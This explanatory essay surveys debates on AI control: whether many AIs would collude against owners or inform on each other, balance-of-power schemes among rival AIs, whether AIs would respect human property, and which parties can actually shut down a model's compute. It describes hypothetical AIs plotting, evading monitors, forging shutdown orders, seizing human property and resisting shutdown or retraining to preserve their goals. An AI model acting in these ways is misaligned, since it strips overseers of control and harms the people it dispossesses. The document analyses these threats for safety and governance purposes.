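If the AIs act independently, the owner can get good protection even when each one is very unlikely to inform. With a 5% chance that each AI talks, the chance that ninety of them all stay silent is below 1%. The AIs can make the same calculation, which may stop them from starting a plot. With the payoffs of the two-AI example, an AI offered a reward of 5 would plot only if it thought its partner was at least 40% likely to plot too. By the same threshold, it would not plot with nineteen partners, because the chance that they would all stay silent is only 38%.

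Most real groups would fall somewhere between the two columns. If the hundred AIs belong to five families of near-copies, and each family decides as one, all of them stay silent 77% of the time. The hundred then protect the owner only as well as five independent watchers would.

AIs from different families can also fail together if their developers made the same mistake. For example, an owner might think that a training method meant to produce informants has a 50% chance of working. If it works, each AI informs with probability 10%, and if it fails, none of them ever will. Each AI then has a 5% chance of informing overall. But there is still about a 50% chance that a hundred of these AIs would all stay silent, and adding a thousand more would not help, because they all depend on the same method.

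Much of the disagreement between Drexler and Yudkowsky is therefore about independence. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* relies on the argument that better reasoners become more alike, which would leave little independence among superintelligences. Even AIs with different aims would agree on facts such as how likely a plot was to succeed, so if the odds were good, all of them would notice.

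However, good reasoners would also all notice if a plot's odds were bad, and Drexler's reply to the worst case relies on this. If the AIs all decide alike and are 95% likely to inform, a plot survives only 5% of the time, even with just two AIs. The outcome then depends on a single decision, which the owner can influence through rewards and tests. Different aims could also preserve some independence among very good reasoners, since one AI might prefer a small, certain reward and another might gamble.

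### Copies, knowledge and the human judge

Independent models are expensive because each needs its own training run, whereas another copy of an existing model costs its developer only the compute to run it. Few companies train the most capable models, so copies and near-copies are likely to be common. Buying from several companies helps only as far as their models differ, and researchers have begun to measure how much they do.

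Drexler accepts that copies may support each other's deceptions even when they receive different questions. For some purposes, he would count any number of copies as one source of information. He would also restrict their messages and have auditors rerun a copy from a saved point in its work under varied conditions. An AI that cannot distinguish a rerun from the original takes a risk each time it deceives.

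AIs that can solve hard problems must know a lot about the world, which makes it difficult to keep them ignorant of their circumstances. A language model trained on much of what people have written online will have learned about AI companies, safety tests and quite possibly this dispute. Drexler answers part of this objection by pointing to Google's translation system, which learned from tens of millions of pairs of sentences without acquiring any goal beyond translation. An AI could also know how companies usually check designs without knowing who will check a particular design.

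That distinction is harder to maintain when the AIs' job is to catch each other. Yudkowsky points out that AIs meant to detect each other's deceptions must think about other minds, and about deception in particular. He would rather build an AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. He does not expect that to succeed either, but he considers it less dangerous than training AIs to spy.

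A human must then decide whether to believe the informant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of projects involve a plot. In an honest project, each of a hundred AIs has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, so there is at least one false alarm 63% of the time. A report therefore raises the chance that a plot is real from 10% to only about 15%. Plotters could make this worse by sending false reports on purpose.

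The owner might respond by waiting for several reports before acting, but this gives up much of the benefit of having many AIs. If each of a hundred independent AIs has a 5% chance of reporting a plot, and the owner acts only after two reports, the plot goes unstopped about 4% of the time instead of 0.6%. If the owner waits for ten reports, it goes unstopped 97% of the time. By waiting, the owner lets a plot survive several defectors, which is another of the conditions that help collusion.

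A critic's reports are more useful when people can check them. Engineers can test a claim that a particular bolt will shear, but they can do very little with a claim that the designer is treacherous. Drexler's scheme is therefore strongest where faults are easy to confirm once a critic points them out. Researchers who study using models to monitor other models treat collusion as a main threat.

### Large groups and pairs

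David A. Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, takes a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. In a comment collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, he agrees with Drexler that developers can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this requires careful design and large ensembles of AIs. For two players without such constraints, as in AI debate, he sides with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the players become more superintelligent.

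There are two reasons to treat pairs differently from larger groups. In the invented figures, two independent AIs stay silent 90% of the time, so the second adds little. A pair also has only one relationship to manage, and each AI knows exactly whose cooperation it needs. Debate relies entirely on the two AIs' opposed scores to overcome these problems.

Davidad himself would prefer to give untrusted AIs work where collusion gains them little. Some programs find mathematical proofs quickly by making clever guesses, and a simple checker can verify a proof whatever guesses led to it. AIs that made the guesses could collude to slow the search down, but they could not get a false proof past the checker. People would still have to make sure they had asked for a proof of the right thing. Davidad gave his wider plan, which uses this method, only about a 30% chance of working in time.

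The calculation of silence leaves out a drawback of large groups. Twenty AIs can form 190 different pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. If two AIs can carry out a plot without the rest seeing it, adding more AIs creates more pairs that could start one. A larger group protects the owner only against plots that many AIs would have to notice.

### Rival AIs with different owners

Drexler's conditions require somebody to choose the AIs and decide what information each one gets. When companies and states run their own AIs, nobody has that authority over all of them, so a balance of power has to work without it.

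The science fiction writer David Brin argues for such a balance in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, an essay for WIRED. He thinks the only method that has ever curbed powerful people is making them compete under rules, in arenas such as courts, markets, science and democracy. People usually imagine AI as the property of a few giant institutions, as a mass of endlessly spreading copies, or as one machine that rules everything. Brin compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism, and doubts that any of them could be held to account.

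Brin would encourage AIs to become separate individuals of "relatively equal competitive strength". Each would have a registered identity tied to a particular piece of computer memory. Customers and other AIs could query that memory to confirm which AI they were dealing with, and refuse to do business with any that failed the check. An AI that exposed another's misdeeds might earn more memory, processing power or access to physical resources. He expects this to keep working after AIs become too fast for human regulators, because the AIs watching them would get faster too.

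Brin's plan conflicts with Drexler's because it needs AIs with reputations, while Drexler would like many AIs to have no past at all. A lasting identity lets people hold an AI responsible for its past actions. It also lets other AIs recognise it, return its favours and punish its betrayals, which would help them stick to a secret bargain.

The venture capitalist Albert Wenger bases his argument on fear instead of rewards. In *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, a 2025 post on his blog, Continuations, he argues against a single national project to build superintelligence. He writes that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war because each could destroy the other, a situation that arose only after spies had passed the secrets of the bomb to the Soviets. In his view, any superintelligence that tried to dominate a world of many would likewise expect the others to attack it, even if none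 of them cared about people.

His title comes from the *Three-Body Problem* novels, in which civilisations stay hidden for fear that a more advanced one will destroy them. Wenger thinks superintelligences might likewise limit their resources to avoid attracting attention. Such an AI could still pursue its own aims, but it would avoid the rapid expansion that people most fear.

Researchers at Google DeepMind are less inclined to let a society of AIs regulate itself. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arise from many agents that individually fall short of it, much as people with limited skills can form a capable company. A developer that tests only single models could miss this. The paper proposes contained markets in which agents trade under rules, with reputations, audits and human oversight. The agents would compete, but the researchers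 still treat the group itself as a possible danger.

### If one AI pulls ahead

A balance of power lasts only while the other AIs can hurt the strongest one. Even a steady lead in time can turn into a growing lead in ability. Suppose one AI is always six months ahead of the rest, and ability, on some scale, doubles every six months. The leader is then twice as capable as its rivals. If AIs take over AI research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. Rivals may catch up by copying or stealing its methods, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb.

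Brin's rewards could widen such a gap, because the best detectives would win the most processing power and so become better detectives. An AI that gained 10% more with each successful report would have about 2.6 times its original processing power after ten reports. In the WIRED essay, Brin calls for AIs of roughly equal strength but describes no way to restore equality once one of them has become much stronger than the others.

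Deterrence has a similar weakness, because an AI that can disarm its rivals in one move need not fear their revenge. In Wenger's own analogy, the United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one. It did not use those years to conquer the world, which suggests that a leader will not always press its advantage, but American leaders had to consider voters, allies and a very large Soviet army. Hiding also undermines deterrence, because AIs cannot threaten a rival over a build-up they have not noticed.

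The DeepMind researchers' markets are better protected from an agent that grows rich by trading, because whoever runs the market can audit it and intervene. But they offer no protection from a company that trains a much stronger model privately and never enters it in the market.

The weaker AIs could band together against a leader, and nineteen of them might defeat one several times as strong as any single opponent. But they would have to exchange messages, trust each other's promises and act at the same moment, all of which would also help them plot against people. An owner who cuts their communications to prevent collusion makes it harder for them to resist an AI that has pulled ahead.

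Drexler avoids this difficulty by putting people in charge of the defence, which they would test in mock battles between AIs. Because the defenders would move first, they could gather enormous physical resources and limit what a later attacker could obtain, so even a stronger AI could achieve little. Some sceptics accept that this might work but expect less careful developers to build a single, more general system first, because that takes far less effort than building a carefully divided one.

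### If the AIs settle without people

A balance can also fail people without breaking down. AIs of equal strength might hold each other to account, but by standards that people had no part in setting. Brin wants people to keep contributing to those standards, and the memory and processing power he would give informants as rewards give AIs a reason to listen. But people can offer these rewards only while they control the supply.

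Brin therefore also appeals to the AIs' own interests. He suggests that separate, identifiable AIs could become citizens, which would be impossible for a program that can copy itself without limit. Citizenship would give them a stake in human institutions, though if they outnumbered people they could vote to change those institutions. Brin (2026) adds in *contemplating artificial intelligence* that AIs may infer from an apparently empty universe that civilisations stagnate when power becomes concentrated. They would then want many kinds of AI to check each other. This reason for preserving variety among AIs would apply equally after people had lost all influence.

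Wenger concedes that many superintelligences might gang up on humanity. Until they did, the AIs' fear of each other would give people some protection, since an AI that seized factories or power stations would reveal itself to the others. The protection would end if the AIs agreed on who could take what, because none would then need to hide.

The DeepMind researchers' proposal comes closest of the three to addressing this danger, because it has people supervise the group as well as its members. An auditor looking at the whole market might see that the agents were dividing it up through trades that would seem ordinary if each agent were examined alone. Fast agents trading constantly would produce more records than people could read, so the auditors would probably be AIs as well. The operator would then have to make sure that the auditors were independent of the traders and of each other.

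## Arguments over whether AIs would respect human property

If AIs reached a settlement among themselves, people would still hold legal title to the factories, power stations and data centres. Some writers think ownership would secure people a comfortable future, because AIs would have their own reasons to leave owners alone. Others expect the titles to become worthless once AIs can safely ignore them.

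### What a title depends on

Ownership depends on other people honouring or enforcing it. A ninety-year-old woman can own a house she could not defend from a burglar, because her neighbours accept that it is hers and the police will remove an intruder. Simon Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, describes property rights as entries in government databases, which hold only while the owner, a state or some other organisation has the power to defend them. On this account, the woman keeps her house because the police have more power than the burglar.

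No police force could evict an AI that was stronger than the state. Either other AIs would have to enforce the owner's claim, or the AI would need a reason to respect it without being forced. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes how enforcement could work among very unequal parties. The weak are safe as long as most of society, measured by power rather than headcount, is committed to crushing anyone who breaks the law. People already rely on this arrangement, since a majority could rob almost any minority today and seldom does. AIs would probably hold back too if the majority does so for reasons that apply to any agent, but they might not if it does so out of empathy or conformism.

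Even if AIs respected human property, people might not keep control. A child who inherits a company owns it, but trustees and managers decide what it does. People might likewise draw an income from an economy run by AIs while having no say in its direction.

### One law for people and AIs

The economist Robin Hanson made an early case for relying on law in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. Most would look for a place where they could prosper without much fear of theft or violence, rather than compare how the inhabitants answer surveys about values. Hanson thinks that once robots are vastly more capable than people, people will be like retirees choosing where to live. They will have few skills to sell, so they should care mainly about whether the robots respect their property.

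Hanson hopes that robots will settle their own disputes under the same law that protects people, which would make that law useful to them whatever they thought of humans. In a follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he explains why they might not remove humans from its protection. Short people could in principle kill all the tall ones. They don't, partly because the attack would be hard to organise, and partly because one massacre would make a second easier, so a short man with blond hair might worry that blonds would be next. Groups with friends and business partners throughout society are even harder to attack, because they hear of the plan early and can suggest a different victim.

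Hanson expects this protection to last if robots stay well integrated into society and grow more powerful gradually, obeying the shared law at each step. He warns against keeping intelligent machines apart or treating them as property, because slaves and other segregated groups have often rebelled. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that people may still have reason to fear robots. He wants people and robots to live intermingled, so that many alliances include both.

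In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AIs would put up with human laws and taxes for the same reason people do, if the burden were light. An American with a six-figure salary gives roughly a fifth of it to old people, most of them strangers, because becoming an outlaw or moving abroad would be worse. She might well move if the rate were 99%. Patel thinks AIs would also need people's computers, capital and physical labour at first, and that an AI that left to build its own civilisation in the desert would fall behind those that stayed.

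However, working taxpayers expect to grow old, and pensioners can vote. A reader of Patel's essay also objects to his example of the American government, which still governs Apple although nobody in 1780 foresaw such a company. The reader points out that this government depends on human workers for its revenue and power, and asks what it would do once it no longer did.

Even if Hanson is right about the law, people in the future he describes would have a secure retirement but not a position of authority. He expects their income to buy "a comfortable if not central place" from which to watch the robots' world.

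### The fear of being next

Hanson assumes that AIs will have some stake in the law. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, wants to give them one deliberately. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be able to refuse work, earn wages and own anything a person can. Humans could own anything except the AIs. A paperclip-maximising AI could then take a job, invest its earnings and buy paperclips. It might prefer to seize the world, but it would have to weigh that against the risk of losing what it had.

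Assadi asks why the other 49 American states do not divide up Alaska, whose private and state property is worth about a trillion dollars. They have enough votes to change the Constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that every other owner in America would begin to worry about losing their property next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so even the states that took Alaska's wealth would find less to buy.

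Assadi's historical example is War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks seized Russian industry and requisitioned the peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also in a civil war, so the seizures cannot account for the whole collapse. In a 2026 interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan raised the point that the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the economy needed. If humans no longer produce anything, taking their property will not reduce production by discouraging them from working.

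Assadi replies that AIs won't stay useful forever. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, ranging from type A, the weakest, to type C, the strongest. Type A AIs might do valuable work today, but they can expect newer AIs to replace them. If they help take humans' property on the grounds that humans are useless, they establish a rule that will later apply to them. Their best protection is to insist that owners keep their property even if they do no work.

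Filan points out that this requires AI progress to continue after humans are obsolete. It also requires that old AIs cannot upgrade themselves, though upgrading seems easier for a machine than for a person. Assadi replies that if upgrades can keep an old AI useful, they may be able to keep people useful too. He also thinks demand could keep changing after the technology stopped improving, so an AI perfectly suited to one fashion would lose its work when fashions changed.

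The most capable AIs might still have nothing to fear from robbing humans. Filan imagines them doing 60% of the work, weaker AIs 40%, and humans none. Assadi thinks that robbing the humans would alarm the weaker AIs, which might strike or demand higher wages. But the strongest AIs, unlike human conquerors, could destroy the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi suggests that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first, since computers are much easier to ruin than land. Filan expects owners to protect such valuable machines better, and both treat this as an open question.

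A single defector could also cause respect for human property to collapse. Filan supposes that each AI has a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and that one seizure gives the others less reason to hold back. If the AIs decide independently, the chance that at least one seizes property is about 10% with twenty AIs and 39% with a hundred. On these assumptions, a larger society of AIs is more dangerous to owners, unless its members stop the first AI that tries.

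Assadi thinks AIs might police theft from humans, because it would endanger the whole system. He says the United States should have policed the white settlers who moved onto Cherokee land. President Andrew Jackson instead broke the government's treaties and removed the Cherokee, which made other tribes less willing to negotiate. Assadi considers Jackson's actions irrational as well as unjust. Filan notes that the United States could hardly have policed its own president.

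Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy may be a more worrying precedent. As Assadi describes it, Jefferson wanted the tribes to adopt modern farming so they would need much less land, and then to give up most of the rest in partly coerced sales. Assadi accepts that the policy was economically rational, though he doesn't call it just. AIs that feared setting a precedent for total confiscation might therefore still press people into a series of bad bargains, each of which would leave people with something and wouldn't look like the end of property.

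Filan asked how much danger would remain if people followed the proposal. Assadi put the risk of an outcome such as extinction or human slavery at 5–10%, and perhaps twice that if AIs had no rights. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that rapidly outgrows the rest of the economy and no longer needs it. Such an AI would have no reason to worry about alarming other owners. Assadi's argument therefore gives reason to expect restraint only where many AIs of different strengths still depend on each other. He also expects AIs to own most property eventually, whether or not people adopt his plan.

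### The city of mice

In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think that AIs could rob people without frightening each other. They compare people to a hen. A man who sees his neighbour take eggs from a hen in the neighbour's own barn does not conclude that the neighbour is a thief. Similarly, if an AI seized human land, other AIs could still trust it as a partner, because they would know that they were not in the hen's position.

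Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to ordinary mice. The mice make the city's decisions by running over a board with the options written on it, and the human residents are legally bound to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot say when this arrangement would collapse or what would replace it, but they predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the power. A law that gives property to a group unable to defend or even understand it is unlikely to last.

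Assadi would answer that people don't trade with mice and hens because they cannot communicate an offer to them. He takes the point from Katja Grace, who observed that ants could clean the insides of pipes for people if the two could communicate. Humans and AIs can already talk to each other. He adds that an ice-cream seller on a beach could not understand how Amazon runs its business, yet Amazon does not take the seller's cart. People may be able to take part in simple property arrangements even if AIs have invented others that people cannot understand.

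But police and courts protect the ice-cream seller, and they are stronger than Amazon. The example shows that a large difference in sophistication does not by itself lead to theft, but not that owners are safe when the more sophisticated party is also stronger than the police.

Filan objects that animals can grasp some basic claims, such as not wanting to die, yet people kill pigs. Assadi replies that pigs don't respect such claims themselves. He also says that most people have never considered that their treatment of animals might set an example for more powerful beings, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. Filan notes that most people who work on the risks of AI do know this and still eat meat. This is slight evidence against the idea that anyone who expects a stronger successor will treat the weak better.

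The disagreement is partly about how AIs would judge each other. If they must predict another AI's behaviour from its record, having robbed people would count against it. Assadi expects AIs to keep relying on records because neural networks are hard to interpret, even for other AIs. If AIs could instead inspect each other's minds or build a trusted successor, they would know directly whether a partner's promises to AIs were reliable, and would learn little more from how it had treated humans.

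AIs may also have less need for law in general. The announcement of *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, attributes the value of law to human weaknesses. Fixed rules help people, who can hold only so much information, favour their friends, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. An agent without those limits has less reason to value the rules. If AIs replaced human law with something that suited them better, Hanson's hope of a single law for everyone would fail, even if the AIs did not intend to rob anybody.

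Lermen argues that an AI could also take human property while obeying the law. A system much cleverer than people could get them to sign everything away in binding contracts, as a fraudster might with a confused old man. Courts sometimes cancel such contracts, but they would have to understand what had happened.

He compares property without power to the gold of the Aztecs, which Spain took because it could. Assadi thinks people exaggerate how much conquerors usually seize. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. He finds Tasmania the hardest case to explain away. British colonists there in the 19th century took everything from a people with far simpler technology and no government that could negotiate. He hopes AIs and people will avoid this by developing under one legal system before the gap between them grows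 that large.

These examples fit his claim that conquest seldom means total confiscation, but they are less reassuring for anyone who hopes to stay in charge. The Aztec royal family, for instance, kept a high rank in Mexico but no longer ruled it.

One reply to Lermen's essay, apparently by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a different reason to think property would survive. AI companies already write specifications for their models' behavior, which include obeying the law. If alignment succeeds in roughly this way, a superintelligence might preserve existing wealth because nobody had told it to do otherwise, and few people with influence over its instructions would want a revolution. This would answer Lermen, but it assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem that ownership was supposed to make less urgent.

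### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein look for a reason for peace that doesn't depend on what AIs infer from each other's crimes. They model the relationship between humans and AIs as a game. The AIs need only be somewhat misaligned, able to plan strategically and moderately capable of acting in the world; they need not be superintelligent.

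Under present law, a company owns its AI and may switch it off or retrain it. The company has good reason to do so if the AI is even partly misaligned. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is much less valuable than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can foresee this and will not achieve its goals if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist. Its resistance gives the company, and perhaps the government, a reason to act sooner. Salib and Goldstein conclude that each side does best to disable the other quickly, although both would be better off at peace.

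The following invented payoffs have the structure they describe. Each cell lists the humans' payoff first, then the AI's.

| | The AI stays peaceful | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans stay peaceful** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **Humans attack** | 8, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that a large reward for informing creates between two AIs. Both sides attack and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 5.

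Threats of punishment do little to change this, because the AI already expects its owner to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving AIs a right not to be shut down would help much, because humans could not credibly promise to honour it as AIs grew more powerful. The dispute over such a right is also roughly a constant-sum game. In the table, each side needs more than 8 from peace to give up attacking, but peace is worth only 10 to both sides combined, so no division satisfies both.

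They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A mutual promise not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But courts can enforce small bargains. For example, people could give an AI computing time for its own projects in return for a cancer drug. Each side values what it receives more than what it gives up, so both gain from trade, and a war would end all future trade.

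If trade adds 10 to each side's payoff from peace, mutual peace is worth 15 to each, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to fight. But peace is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more than 12.5% likely to stay peaceful. If trade adds only 4, that threshold rises to 50%. Trade therefore makes it much less risky to trust the other side, but some trust is still necessary.

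The result depends on the AI getting something from people that it would lose by attacking them. If its gain from trade fell below 3, attacking would again be its better choice whatever people did. A stronger AI would also have less reason to choose peace. If trade still added 10, but war did the AI so little harm that it got 7 even when people fought back, it would prefer peace only if it were more than 50% sure that people would choose peace too.

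Salib and Goldstein think people may have something to sell for longer than most expect. At first, people may be better than AIs at some tasks. Later they may have only a comparative advantage, which means they give up less than an AI would by doing a particular job. Suppose an hour of an AI's time is worth $1,000 in drug research, and a person needs ten hours to inspect a building that the AI could inspect in one. The AI still gains by hiring the person for anything under $100 an hour.

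That calculation assumes that AI time is scarce. If the AI could run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, the copy would do the inspection, and the person could charge no more than 50 cents an hour. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Paul Crowley, who asks why anyone would employ him if a model did everything better, faster and "for less than it costs me to eat". Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is possible, but the wage might not keep a person alive. Trade with people might also be worth less to the AI than the land and electricity they use.

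Assadi's argument relies on AIs fearing for their own property, so it doesn't require people to be useful. Salib and Goldstein's argument does, whether or not AIs have that fear. Neither argument would give people much protection if AIs had nothing to buy from humans and could single them out without fearing for their own property, as farmers can with hens.

Lawmakers would also have to agree to give AIs these rights, as they have long done for corporations. But Chesterman (2026) concludes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that neither the practical nor the moral grounds for extending legal personhood to AI are sufficient yet. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that conflict could still break out in many ways after AIs had rights. They regard the rights as a foundation for further law, since there is little point in imposing duties on an AI that has nothing to lose.

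### Rich owners without control

Some people expect ownership to matter more after AI takes over most work. Trammell and Patel explain why in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich buy more equipment, each piece earns them less and workers' time becomes more valuable. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit, so each new robot could go on earning, and owners' share of all income would rise towards 100%.

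The people who were richest when this happened, or their heirs, would end up with nearly everything. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has it all. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest recorded figure for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

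This model describes how wealth would be divided if people continued to own it, but doesn't explain why they would. Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, but objects that the most important ones are unstated: that human owners survive, make sound decisions among much cleverer minds, and have their claims respected without limit. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Patel addresses part of this gap in his essay on giving AIs a stake, where he says that humanity's whole position depends on the survival of the present system of law and property.

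In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge doubts that people would stay in charge even if AIs broke no laws. He compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they seemed well placed to profit from industrialization, which needed huge investments. But they lost their dominance within a century or two, in many countries without violence.

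Millidge argues that the old landowners failed to capture all the new wealth from factories and railways partly because they knew more about farms. They also could not easily buy a share of everything new, because much of the growth came from small firms that expanded with their own profits. And a landlord who didn't know how much a factory would earn on his land could not set a rent that captured all the gain. AIs could similarly build up savings from whatever human owners failed to collect.

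Even small losses would add up. If human owners' share of the economy shrinks by 1% in each round of investment, it halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today. Suppose, less drastically, that the human share shrinks by a tenth each time the economy doubles. After twenty doublings, people would own 12% of the economy and be about 127,000 times richer than at the start. They might be very happy with their wealth even though AIs made nearly all the decisions.

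People could lose control of companies well before they lost their majority of shares. Shareholders already struggle to supervise managers, who know far more about the company and care more about any particular decision. If the managers were AIs that thought faster than their investors and worked in industries the investors did not understand, shareholders' votes might merely approve what the AIs had already decided.

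Readers of Millidge's essay on the forum LessWrong disputed its historical claims. One said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived with their titles, and that 18th-century Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles, most of whose descendants do not live on rents. Both sides could be right about different things, since some noble families kept their money but the nobility as a class no longer governs.

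Another reader argued that the analogy to aristocrats would fail if AIs were reliably aligned. Aristocrats would have kept their position if they had owned most of the capital and a matching share of the new industrialists had been devoted to enriching them. Likewise, human investors with loyal AIs would not be at a disadvantage in knowledge or skill. This seems correct, but the owners would then be relying on their AIs' loyalty to stay in control, since legal ownership alone would not be enough.

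AIs can build up fortunes only if they can own things, which current law does not allow. The rights that Assadi, Salib and Goldstein recommend would therefore open the leak that Millidge describes. Millidge instead wants people to prevent AIs from becoming independent agents that can copy themselves, trade and pay their own way. Mowshowitz expects AIs with property rights to end up with all the capital even if they respect human claims. He thinks that if people's wealth didn't shrink fast enough, the AIs might take it while still respecting each other's property.

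The state might share out the income, as it does now with pensions. But *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that once machines replace labour, societies will have weaker incentives to care about people. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe a similar worry. Democracy and the welfare state may have spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed workers, who could organise and strike, so both could decline once workers are no longer needed. Trammell and Ho do not think this decline is inevitable, since rich countries still support many people whose labour is worth little.

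They arrange proposals for sharing the wealth by how much control each would give people. Cash payments give very little, since citizens can only vote for politicians who regulate and tax the firms. A state investment fund gives somewhat more, because the government can also act as a shareholder. Personal shares with voting rights let citizens influence the firms directly. The proposal that gives people the most control is for each person to own particular machines, along with a device that could redirect, shut down or destroy them. People could then withdraw their capital as strikers withdraw their labour, provided the device still worked when an AI tried to disable it.

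## What the owner of the chips can and cannot control

A shutdown device is useful only to someone who can get a signal to it. For an AI model, that signal may depend on the building, the power supply, the network, several layers of software and the staff who maintain them. The owner of the chips may control only a few of these.

### From the deed to the computation

Running a large model requires a building with enough electricity and cooling for thousands of chips. Each chip starts up with firmware, low-level software that the chip's designer writes and signs with a digital key so that the chip can reject forgeries. Cluster software then connects the chips and assigns jobs to them. Someone with the right credentials (passwords or digital keys) uses this software to load the model's weights into the chips' memory, and the model can then receive requests over the network.

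| Link | Who usually holds it | What the chip owner loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The buyer, sometimes subject to a lender's claim | The right to sell or reclaim the chips through a court |
| Building and power | A data-centre operator and an electricity utility | The ability to cut the power by hand |
| Network | The data-centre operator and telecoms companies | The ability to isolate a model and keep its weights from leaving |
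| Chip firmware | The chip designer | Assurance that the chips will start and report their activity truthfully |
| Cluster software | A cloud company or its customer | The choice of which jobs run |
| Credentials | Administrators, and programs that act for them | The ability to log in and to lock others out |
| Weights | The model's developer, unless it has published them | The ability to retire a model for good |
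| Staff | Whoever employs the engineers, technicians and guards | The means of carrying out an order on the site |

An owner who lacks one means of control can sometimes use another. If software permissions fail to keep an AI out, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the owner can still send someone to cut the power. But that person has to receive the order, believe it is genuine and obey it. An AI that was very good at persuasion or forgery could interfere with the order without controlling the power switch.

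The chip owner, cloud operator and model developer are often different companies. A large example is Anthropic's use of Colossus 1, a site with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, according to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would get the site's entire capacity, more than 300 megawatts. Willison (2026) later quoted the terms from SpaceX's S-1, which a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, with a reduced fee in the first two months. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

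SpaceX could therefore take its compute back without having to show that Claude had harmed anyone. But three months is much too long to wait in an emergency, and SpaceX might have to defend itself in court if it cut the power sooner. Either way, it would stop Claude only at its own sites, because Anthropic also runs the model on Amazon's and Google's machines. Anthropic can withdraw Claude everywhere it controls the weights, but it cannot enter SpaceX's building and disconnect the machines. Nvidia, which owns neither the site nor the model, writes the firmware that the chips need to start.

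The seller can also keep some control after a sale. Nvidia can reclaim chips from cloud companies whose data centres fall behind schedule, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) summarises in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Before allocating chips, Nvidia asks these companies who their customers are and how much capacity each needs.

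### Why governments regulate compute

Governments care about the chips because they want a say in who develops advanced AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) explains why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Compute is detectable because large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. A 300-megawatt site uses about as much power as 250,000 American homes, so its owner would struggle to hide it from the local utility.

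Compute is also excludable. A seller can refuse to deliver a chip, and a chip that is busy with one customer's work is unavailable to everyone else, whereas a thousand people can copy the same algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Legislators can write such a figure into law, as in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

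Only a few firms can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest patterns. A government with influence over any of these firms can affect the global supply. Sastry and his co-authors argue that compute can therefore help governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence which systems get built, and enforce rules.

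These advantages are greatest for training, which needs a lot of compute in one place for weeks or months. They are much smaller for a finished model running on a few machines.

### Location checks and remote switches in 2026

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and its problems enforcing the restrictions show how much control a government has over chips after they are sold. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with his company's chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

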